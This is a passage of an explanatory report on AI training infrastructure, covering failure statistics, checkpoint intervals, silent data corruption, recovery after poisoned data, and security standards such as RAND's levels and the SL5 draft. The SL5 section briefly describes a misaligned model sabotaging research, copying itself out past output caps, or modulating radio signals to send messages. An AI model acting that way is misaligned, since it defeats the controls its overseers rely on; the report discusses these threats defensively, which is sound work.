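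*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta data on 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table groups them by where the fault arose.

| Source of the fault | Share | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32% | Faulty memory and faulty computation |
| Servers | 41% | Faulty devices on the PCIe connection, maintenance, operating system faults, reboots and disks |
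| Network and communication software | 14% | Timeouts, switches and cables |
| Other software | 7% | Programming errors |
| Numerical errors | 5% | Impossible values and silent data corruption |
| Unknown | 1% | |

Monitoring the three levels that ETSI requires would cover most of these interruptions. But programming and numerical errors, which cause about one in eight, can occur while every chip, server and cable appears to be working.

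Some faults are much harder to find than others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's operators usually notice a fault with a clear error message within about a minute and locate it in 2 to 15 minutes. But a job that hangs may produce no message until a timer runs out 30 or 60 minutes later. In one such case, engineers took more than an hour and a half to find the cause.

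A hang is hard to diagnose because thousands of healthy GPUs are all waiting for the broken one. Meta's diagnostic tool records which data exchange each GPU is waiting for and follows the chain of waits to the GPU that never joined. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. ByteDance sometimes uses the cruder method of removing a whole group of suspect machines, since losing a few healthy ones is less wasteful than keeping the entire job waiting.

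### Backup and restart

After an alert, the recovery module in ETSI's design saves the intermediate data, works out the cause and deals with it, for example by moving the job to other accelerators or restarting the software. It then resumes training from the saved data. If the platform itself is damaged, an administrator may first have to restore it from the minimal system.

The module saves the data only after something has gone wrong, and if an accelerator has failed, the data in its memory is probably already gone. Operators therefore save checkpoints at regular intervals during the run. A checkpoint is a copy of everything the job needs to continue, including the model's parameters and the run's place in the training data.

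ETSI uses two standard measures for recovery. The recovery point objective is the longest acceptable time between the last saved state and a failure, so it limits how much work can be lost. The recovery time objective is the target time for getting the job running again. Suppose a platform saves a checkpoint at 12:00, a server fails at 12:14 and training resumes at 12:20. The job has lost 14 minutes of work and been idle for six. If the recovery point objective is 15 minutes and the recovery time objective is five, the platform has met the first but missed the second.

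ETSI doesn't set a figure for either objective, so a buyer should put both in the contract.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but training may have to pause for each one. The standard approximation for the best interval is:

interval = √(2 × checkpoint cost × mean time between failures)

If a checkpoint takes 60 seconds and failures come three hours (10,800 seconds) apart on average, the interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

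The formula balances the time spent saving checkpoints against the work lost to failures. The share of time spent saving is the time it takes to save one checkpoint divided by the interval between checkpoints. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of work lost is half the interval divided by the time between failures. The total loss is smallest when the two shares are equal, as the table shows for the same example.

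| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost in failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The total changes little for intervals between 10 and 30 minutes, so an operator doesn't need exact figures. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces the formula to work by Young in 1974 and derives a version that also allows for restart time. A ten-minute restart raises the interval in this example only from 19 minutes to about 20.5. The team that trained Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, derived the same square-root rule and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

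Shortening the pause for each checkpoint helps far more than adjusting the interval between checkpoints. The formula counts only the time that training is paused, so if the platform finishes writing in the background and training pauses for one second, the best interval falls to about two and a half minutes and the total loss to 1.4%. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance saves a checkpoint after every training step, with less than 0.9% overhead. Each backup is on machines outside the group that is likely to fail together, so the job can restart without fetching terabytes from remote storage.

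Shorter pauses may also help the electricity supplier. While training Llama 3, Meta found that a data centre's power demand can change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs stop together to wait for a checkpoint.

### What large runs achieve

Large training jobs fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time.

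Unexpected interruptions to this run came about every 3.1 hours, and those caused by hardware came about every four. Later papers, including the one by Wan and colleagues, cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. Dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions gives that figure, so it also counts planned maintenance and software faults.

More recent runs have done better, and two of them used more chips than Llama 3. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because each company defines productive time differently.

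| Training job | Accelerators | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job, 2025 | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 Google TPUs | 93.4% |
| Meta, recurring job, 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |

Meta's servers also seem to fail less often than the ones used for Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If the Llama 3 servers had eight GPUs each, their rate was about 3.8.

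These improvements are harder to maintain as training runs get larger. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run and 93% for Gemini 2.5. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. A full restart at that size takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

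Both companies now try to avoid stopping the whole job. Meta's new method divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and it later copies the current state from a healthy group. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause to three minutes, which should raise productive time to 80%. The evidence that the method doesn't harm the model is weaker, since it comes from experiments with 256 GPUs.

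Google's system also continues training with fewer chips when some fail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports losing tens of seconds per interruption instead of ten minutes or more, and training at about 97% of normal speed while the failed chips recover.

### Errors that nobody notices

These figures describe faults that stop or visibly disturb a run. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without an error message, and training continues. The wrong value can spread quickly because the accelerators regularly combine their corrections to the model.

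Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for such errors during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three caused a visible failure. At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a job on 100,000 would have one every 19 hours.

Training often calculates the same thing twice to save memory. Their detector compares the two results and adds quick arithmetic checks to some of the other calculations. When a result looks wrong, the detector repeats the calculation during an idle moment to confirm the fault. The detector slowed training by only 0.86%. In a separate test on eight faulty machines, it found all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because all eight machines had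 passed offline tests before they entered service.

Testing new hardware is not enough either. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, while about 40% appeared after roughly a year of use.

The faults are also inconsistent. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six went wrong at different steps, and the other four looked normal. An engineer who repeated the run once and saw no problem could easily have blamed the software.

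### Should training resume from the moment of the fault?

ETSI requires the recovery service to restore a run "to the time point of system abnormality". This is the right aim after an ordinary accident, such as a power supply failure, because the model was sound a moment earlier and restoring it to a point closer to the failure saves more work. A platform that saves every 19 minutes can't quite achieve this, but one that saves after every step comes very close.

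Resuming from the latest state is dangerous after tampering or silent corruption, because that state may already be damaged. Suppose an attacker slips a poisoned dataset into a run at 09:00 and the platform notices at 17:00. Restoring the 17:00 state brings back a model that has trained on the poisoned data for eight hours. ETSI's 2023 procedure makes this more likely, because its recovery module saves the state after the alert and resumes from that copy. Yet ETSI explicitly intends the service for attacks as well as accidents.

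"The time point of system abnormality" could mean when the fault began rather than when the platform noticed it. That reading makes more sense, but the platform often doesn't know when a fault began. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault affecting 0.01% of steps takes about 10,000 steps to become visible and damages ten or more checkpoints in that time. At 20 seconds a step, the delay is more than two days.

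*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the formula for checkpoint intervals remains a reasonable guide to how often to save even when detection is slow. But the operator also has to decide how many old checkpoints to keep, which the formula does not determine. With a 19-minute interval and an eight-hour detection delay, about 25 checkpoints are suspect. A platform that keeps only the latest ten has no clean checkpoint left and must restart the run from the beginning.

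A platform does not always need to return to an earlier checkpoint after an error. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues while others keep distorting later updates, and the size of the initial error is a poor guide to the lasting damage. If the platform detects the error at once, it may only have to repeat one step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found this effective on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Deliberate tampering is unlikely to fade, because a competent attacker will choose a change that lasts.

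A safer rule would be to restore the latest state that the operator has good reason to trust. A signature on the checkpoint is not enough by itself. As with a log entry, it shows that nobody has changed the file since the platform saved it, but not that the contents were right then. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the operator can test a checkpoint by repeating some of the steps before it on different hardware and comparing the results. ByteDance found that making its training repeatable had no measurable effect on speed.

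The operator needs logs to detect poisoned data, because repeating the training steps with the same data would produce the same model. If a reliable log entry records when someone replaced the dataset, the operator can identify the last clean checkpoint.

The operator should keep some older checkpoints for weeks, in storage where neither the training job nor its administrators can delete them. Each checkpoint is a nearly complete copy of the model, so it needs the same encryption and access control as the finished model.

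The platform should also restart differently after an ordinary fault than after a suspected attack. ETSI requires the service to be able to resume training as soon as the platform has recovered, which is sensible after a fault such as a broken fan. After a suspected attack, a person should first choose a checkpoint and confirm that the attacker can no longer get in.

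## How do other specifications set the bar?

ETSI sets the same minimum for every platform, whether it runs a shop's chatbot or trains a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal. Its threat analysis lists what attackers may do, but not the skill or funding of the attackers that a conforming platform should withstand. Other specifications start from the attacker, the organisations that share responsibility, a single chip, or a general catalogue of controls adapted to AI.

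### Levels graded by attacker

The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The report covers only the theft of a model's weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and collected 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each of five kinds of attacker would be to succeed against an average technology company. Each kind of attacker has a corresponding security level, which includes defences against every attack on which that attacker scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weakest kinds of attacker and higher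 for the two strongest, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
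| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

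Each level includes the requirements of those below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company that announces it has reached SL2 is therefore not claiming to protect against its own staff.

A platform that meets ETSI's baseline doesn't automatically reach even SL1, because RAND's levels also cover organisational measures such as employee training and incident response. But RAND's levels leave out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, which account for 14 of the 21 threats to assets on ETSI's list.

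The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less as the attacker got stronger. They largely accepted the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It defines SL5 as security that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, so even a perfect implementation would not prove that a system can stop them.

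The scale is still useful because it makes a buyer and a supplier specify which attacker they mean. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the same method to research ideas, listing 44 attacks and five separate levels. Ideas need their own levels because someone can reveal one in a short conversation. Weights are easier to contain because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers.

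### What the highest level would demand

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft came out in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Besides theft of weights, it covers the integrity and availability of models, research software, and the data that enters and leaves a model.

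The draft puts all work on protected models inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each a group of machines in a single building (unlike the enclaves inside a processor described earlier). Training and inference happen in these weight enclaves, while researchers and AI agents run experiments in the wider isolated network. The table compares some of the draft's requirements with ETSI's.

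| Subject | ETSI baseline | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Authenticated and authorised parties only | None |
| Data leaving the weights' machines | Traffic control recommended | Hardware caps the rate |
| Software near the weights | Secure boot | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming |
| Connections between accelerators | No specific rule | Encryption required |
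| Control of accelerator memory | Isolation between tenants | The accelerator itself can refuse the host access |
| Physical attack on chips | No specific rule | Tamper protection for processor cores and memory |
| Radio signals from equipment | No specific rule | Shielded buildings and racks |
| Staff | Least privilege | Five tiers of vetting; two people present in secure areas |

The draft's shielding requirement goes far beyond ordinary practice. Racks that hold protected models must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. The draft requires this because spies can reconstruct data from such signals and because an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send a message.

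The cap on outgoing data is the most original measure, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and each agent writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. A hundred agents then need 20 kilobytes a second. If the hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, a thief who used the entire connection would need just over three years to extract the weights. But 10,000 agents need two megabytes a second, and at that rate the thief could extract them in under 12 days.

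Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the text in the example, removing it would extend the 12 days to almost four months. That helps, but it is still a short time for an attacker prepared to work for years, so a company with many agents would also have to watch for unusual traffic.

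The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. This only partly fills a gap in ETSI's threat list, because the first version has no measures aimed specifically at such a model. Several of its general measures would still help. A hardware cap slows a model's escape as much as a spy's theft, and agents' experiments run on confined machines away from the weights.

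The rule that accelerators must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer looks too weak for the assumed attacker, because a state that stole the manufacturer's key could sign its own firmware. The Caliptra design can also require the owner's signature, which would be safer.

### Cost and feasibility

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not then possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow a company's work. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limiting the output rate an excellent defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others considered it both useless and crippling.

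The SL5 draft would also cost a company revenue, because a network without outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet. The company would have to earn its money from other models or from a less protected copy. The draft predicts that the most valuable models will increasingly work inside the company, automating its research. That may turn out to be right, but the company would be giving up reliable income for a return that is uncertain.

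Training across several sites also becomes difficult. Weight enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites that train separately and exchange corrections by courier once a day. They list this among their open questions, along with whether private background checks can ever be good enough. A company can interview an applicant's acquaintances, but it can't search government intelligence files.

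The draft also notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the host's processor, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to control it. Designers have to build such features into a chip years before it goes on sale. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that need SL5 could arrive before the buildings and chips that provide it.

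One lesson from the design exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) is that adding more controls to an ordinary data centre, the "general purpose + controls" approach, has limited upside. The paper favours a special-purpose building that works more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that organisations could build such centres today with proven technology. This is consistent with the 2024 report because the new design avoids the hardest problems by giving up flexibility. It suits an emergency service that runs one fixed model, but not a laboratory that changes its software every day. The design still has to be worked out in detail and prototyped, so the cost and the daily inconvenience remain estimates. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national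 programme to close the remaining gap. Public funding would make sense if the theft of a model endangered people other than the company's shareholders, since the company has little reason to pay to protect them.

Most platforms don't need any of this, and the middle of the scale is more relevant to them. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 alongside the one on SL5. An SL3 standard would probably be useful to far more operators, because nearly all operators have insiders and few face a billion-dollar attack.

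### China's national framework

China's counterpart to the ETSI documents is GB/T 45958-2025, *Cybersecurity technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It was issued on 1 August 2025 and took effect on 1 February 2026. It covers the design, construction, use and maintenance of AI computing platforms and, like ETSI's documents, is intended for data centres and edge computing.

The committee published a draft for comment in May 2023. Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) describes guidance on the platform's security modules and service interfaces, which sounds close to ETSI's report of the same year. The final version's headings instead cover security functions, security management and the responsibilities of each party. Platform components appear only in an informative appendix, as they do in ETSI's 2026 specification.

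| | GB/T 45958-2025 | ETSI's 2026 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Resources, scheduling, application support | Hardware, basic software, application enabling |
| Main division | Functions by layer, then management, then roles | Six groups of requirements and seven services |
| Duties of organisations | In the same document, for four roles | In a separate standard for AI models and systems |
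| Personal information | Its own heading | No group or service of its own |
| General security rules | From national standards for IT systems, cloud services and data | From a standard for consumer devices |

The four roles are platform provider, data provider, model provider and application provider. Putting them in the platform standard avoids the confusion ETSI created by calling the platform a "system operator". A company that rents out machines can see which chapter applies to it, but the list has no separate entry for the tenant.

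The general rules in the Chinese standard are also better chosen. It incorporates, among other documents, China's basic requirements for protecting information systems and its security requirements for cloud services. Both are meant for the kind of computer that hosts AI, whereas ETSI's borrowed list still refers to consumer devices.

However, a supplier would find it easier to check a product against the ETSI text. The Chinese document is a framework, with headings for monitoring, auditing and risk management but no chapter of tests. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may ignore unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it, although Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry classifies it as cybersecurity regulation that "enters into force".

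Huawei is listed first among the organisations that drafted the specification, followed by state institutes, telecoms companies and other technology firms. Manufacturers know what is practical, but they also have an interest in rules that their products already meet.

### A standard for the chip alone

A standard for one component can be much more exact than a platform standard, which has to leave room for many designs. One example is the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (T/CSAC 024-2025), which the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC) issued in November 2025. It took effect on 28 May 2026 and has 19 provisions, 11 mandatory and eight recommended.

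| Group | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A unique identifier for each chip | An identity certificate; resistance to side-channel attacks and to fault injection |
| Interfaces | A way to close debugging ports; no route around the protections; authentication for debugging and serial ports | None |
| Firmware | No serious flaw that became public over six months ago; recovery from damage; verified updates; no return to older versions | Checks at start-up; protection of the start-up firmware while the chip runs |
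| Key storage | Secure storage on the chip | None |
| Cryptography | At least the first security level of a national chip standard | None |
| Fault detection | Alerts or logs for power loss, broken connections and damaged firmware | None |
| Data protection | None | A built-in root key; encryption of models and data; a trusted execution environment |

In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock frequency or temperature at the right moment, so that it makes a mistake such as skipping a signature check.

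The mandatory rules mostly cover the chip itself. The measures that directly protect a model are all recommendations, and so is checking firmware at start-up, which ETSI makes mandatory for platforms. A chip can therefore pass without offering any way to encrypt a model. However, the rule on old firmware is mandatory, and ETSI's own security clauses have no equivalent. The rule on ports also avoids ETSI's contradiction by requiring both a way to close the chip's debugging port and a login for when the port is open.

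Unlike other specifications, the standard has a test for every provision. To check recovery, the tester cuts the power during a firmware update and sees whether the chip repairs itself. To check the root key, the tester encrypts data on one device and tries to decrypt it on another. For side-channel attacks, the tester measures power use or electromagnetic signals at least 100,000 times while the chip handles its secret key. For fault injection, the tester makes at least 10,000 attempts. The manufacturer must tell the tester exactly when the sensitive operation happens, so the tester doesn't spend the weeks a real attacker might need to find out.

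The test for the trusted execution environment includes attempts to read the protected memory through the operating system, through the hypervisor and with a physical probe. This makes it stricter than the guarantees of AMD and Intel, which exclude physical probing. The test applies to the accelerator's own memory, so it wouldn't reveal a weakness in the host's memory, where researchers have used such a probe to extract keys.

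Recommended provisions don't count towards conformity, but a manufacturer can choose to be tested on them. A buyer could therefore ask for test results for all 19 provisions, not just the 11 a certificate covers.

Numerical criteria make a test repeatable but not necessarily sufficient. A chip that shows no leakage in 100,000 measurements might show it in ten million, and a state agency has the resources to take that many. The six-month limit is also lenient, since a chip can pass with a serious flaw that attackers have known about for five months. The standard doesn't cover isolating tenants or encrypting the connections between chips, so a server full of conforming chips can still leak data.

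The cryptography rule may matter most to foreign suppliers. The only accepted evidence is a certificate from China's commercial cryptography testing centre, so a chip with excellent cryptography would fail without one.

### Control catalogues adapted to AI

The American approach starts from a catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which contains hundreds of controls for any kind of computer system. Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular kind of system, fills in the blanks and adds guidance. The SL5 draft is an overlay, partly because many organisations with high security needs already use the catalogue.

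An engineer who already knows the catalogue has to learn only what the SL5 draft adds to it. For dual authorisation, for example, the catalogue requires two people to approve certain commands but leaves the list of commands blank. The SL5 draft adds that the list should concentrate on operations involving protected models and their keys, and that at least one of the two people must belong to the draft's most thoroughly vetted tier.

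NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (May 2025) adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to supercomputers, including those that train large AI models. These machines have special hardware, very fast networks and complicated arrangements for users, and they have to stay fast. A security program that inspects every message may be harmless on an office network but slow traffic between thousands of accelerators intolerably. The overlay builds on NIST's moderate baseline, and NIST grades its baselines by how much harm a security failure would do rather than by who might attack. The moderate baseline is a reasonable starting point for a university's cluster, but too low for a model whose theft would threaten national security.

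In NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) apply the supercomputer work to infrastructure built for AI and look for threats and gaps. The draft appeared on 27 July 2026, with comments due by 25 September. It doesn't set requirements, but it could lead to an AI data centre standard, since Tomlinson was due to present a framework for one at the July workshop.

Supercomputers are an imperfect model for AI platforms. The users of a research cluster are usually known people with accounts, while an AI platform may serve millions of strangers and run programs that a model has just written. A supercomputer overlay would need new guidance on both points before it could be used for AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems, and that operators hesitate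 to isolate a suspicious machine when stopping it wastes expensive computing time. It still recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding what AI needs, which is sensible for most platforms. Comer and Young found this approach limited, but they had different attackers in mind, so both conclusions can be right.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has its own catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. Version 1.1 came with separate guidelines for each role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes model providers as organisations that develop, train and distribute the models that others build on. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers organisations that use AI services, and makes them responsible for controls on AI within their own organisation.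 Each guide covers the whole matrix, so two companies with different roles can compare what each has to do about the same control.

That is a practical advantage over ETSI's platform specification, which leaves much of the division to contracts. But a role guide helps only if the parties agree on their roles. For example, a bank that adapts a model for its own staff is a customer of the original developer and arguably also a model provider.

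### Keeping weights from an administrator

Suppose an administrator with a valid login wants to copy a company's model weights and sell them. The table shows how each document would word a rule against this and what the administrator could still try. Most wordings are paraphrases, but those for the Chinese framework and the AI Controls Matrix are illustrations based on how each document divides responsibility.

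| Document | The rule | What the administrator could still try |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's specification | The platform keeps stored models confidential and admits only authorised parties | Misuse the key server, if the same staff run it |
| RAND's SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through an interface that resists copying, and sensitive actions need several approvals | Find a flaw in the interface, or mislead a colleague |
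| SL5 draft | Two people approve each operation on the weights, one of them a specially vetted custodian, and hardware limits what can leave | Recruit the custodian too, and smuggle out a disk |
| GB/T 45958 | The platform provider controls identities and audits the logs; the model provider protects its model | Act before anyone reads the logs |
| T/CSAC 024 | The chip should offer a protected environment for model parameters in use | Copy the file before it reaches the chip |
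| NIST's catalogue | The organisation requires two approvals for the commands on its list | Use a command that nobody put on the list |
| AI Controls Matrix | The model provider and the customer each apply the access control to their own systems | Exploit a gap that each thought the other had closed |

The ETSI wording is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an administrator may well be an authorised party. RAND's wording is much better because it allows for people who need to use the weights and focuses on preventing them from taking a copy. Only the chip standard includes a test, but its rule is a recommendation and covers a small part of the route.

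A buyer can combine the best parts of these specifications in a contract, for example: "No single person, including any administrator, can obtain the decrypted weights. The supplier shall demonstrate this by giving an independent tester an administrator's rights and allowing the tester to try." The second sentence is as important as the first because a supplier who requires two people to approve an export may have forgotten the nightly backup, and a tester with a week to look is likely to find it.

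### A check from a list of risks

A list of risks can reveal gaps in a set of requirements. SecurityWeek reported on a Lava Labs list that ranks the most severe risks to AI data centres and gives an attack scenario and countermeasures for each. The list's message is that operators shouldn't use an existing data centre as the blueprint for an AI one.

Two of the entries raise the shortage of GPUs, which most of these specifications hardly address. An operator who can't get the preferred processors may buy less suitable ones that have weaker isolation and are more likely to have been tampered with in transit. Such an operator could still conform to ETSI's rules, because they only recommend hardware isolation. The chip standard would rule out poor firmware but not poor isolation. The SL5 draft comes closest to addressing the problem, since it requires companies to inspect components, test a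 sample of accelerators before accepting them and seek several suppliers where possible. But seeking several suppliers doesn't help when only one exists, and a company that has waited a year for its chips will be tempted to accept them even if the sample fails the test.

As a simple safeguard, the operator could write down before ordering which security features it will not give up for earlier delivery. If it has to accept chips with weaker security anyway, it can reserve them for tenants who get a whole server to themselves.

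### The specifications side by side

In the table, "binding" refers to the document's own wording and status, leaving aside any law or contract that makes it compulsory.

| Specification | Scope | Attacker assumed | How binding | How testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's 2026 specification | The platform's hardware, software and services | Many kinds, with no stated level of skill | Mandatory and recommended provisions | Partly; few measurable thresholds |
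| RAND's security levels | Theft of weights, including by staff and through buildings | Five grades, from amateurs to top-priority state operations | Advice | Individual measures, yes; the claim to stop a given attacker, hardly |
| SL5 draft | Models, research secrets, staff, buildings and suppliers | A state with 1,000 experts and $1 billion | Voluntary early draft | Many precise rules, but important limits still open |
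| GB/T 45958-2025 | The platform, its management and four roles | No grading by attacker | Recommended national standard | No test chapter |
| T/CSAC 024-2025 | One accelerator chip | Someone with software access or laboratory equipment | Voluntary association standard; 11 provisions needed to conform | A test for every provision |
| NIST's supercomputer overlay | High-performance computing systems, including AI training | Graded by harm instead of by attacker | Guidance for adapting a catalogue | By assessing each control |
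| AI Controls Matrix | Organisations that provide or use AI | No grading by attacker | Voluntary industry framework | By auditing each organisation |

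## Who must meet these requirements, and who checks?

Nobody has to follow ETSI's 2026 specification unless a contract, public tender or law requires it. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which governs European standards, defines European Standards and documents such as ETSI's technical specifications as texts "with which compliance is not compulsory". In the specification, "shall" marks what a supplier must do to claim conformity, but the supplier doesn't have to make that claim.

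### How a voluntary specification becomes binding

A contract is the simplest way to make the requirements binding. A tenant can require its platform operator to meet them, and can also make any "should" mandatory. However, a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a hospital buys an AI service from a firm that rents its servers, the hospital usually can't enforce the firm's contract with the data centre.

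Public authorities can name the specification in a tender, which then affects every bidder. EU procurement rules generally require an authority that names a standard to accept equivalent solutions too, so a bidder could offer a platform built to a different specification and argue that it is just as secure. The authority would find this argument hard to judge because ETSI's text has so few measurable limits.

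A harmonised standard has the strongest legal effect. If a product follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard gains this status once the European Commission has requested it in support of a particular law, a European standards organisation has adopted it as a European Standard, and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

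ETSI's platform specification meets none of these conditions. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the EU's AI Act. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025), chair of the ETSI committee behind the specification, told a workshop that ETSI had not been invited to respond to that request, although he considered its work relevant to the Act. EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline for AI models and systems, is a full European Standard, but the Commission did not request it either.

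When ETSI announced the platform specification in June 2026, it said that the document supports compliance with the AI Act. A secure platform can help a company comply, but a supplier can't use the specification as legal proof of compliance, because the notice at the front gives no warranty that the document "conforms to any law".

A Commission request would also change who decides. ETSI has over 900 member organisations, many of them companies, but only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt a standard the Commission has requested. Chip and server makers could still help draft it but would not have the final vote.

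### EU law

The AI Act puts its cybersecurity duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. To meet those duties, the provider has to obtain what it needs from the platform operator.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, these systems need an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article doesn't mention servers or accelerators. But one of the Act's explanatory passages, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, includes attacks through "the underlying ICT infrastructure", so a provider can't ignore the platform. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside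 hacker better than a platform administrator who misuses a valid login.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting these duties, as long as the design doesn't change.

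One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it covers quality management, so providers still have none that explains what "appropriate" cybersecurity means. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* treats appropriateness as a judgement that depends on context, not a yes-or-no test, although a violation can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

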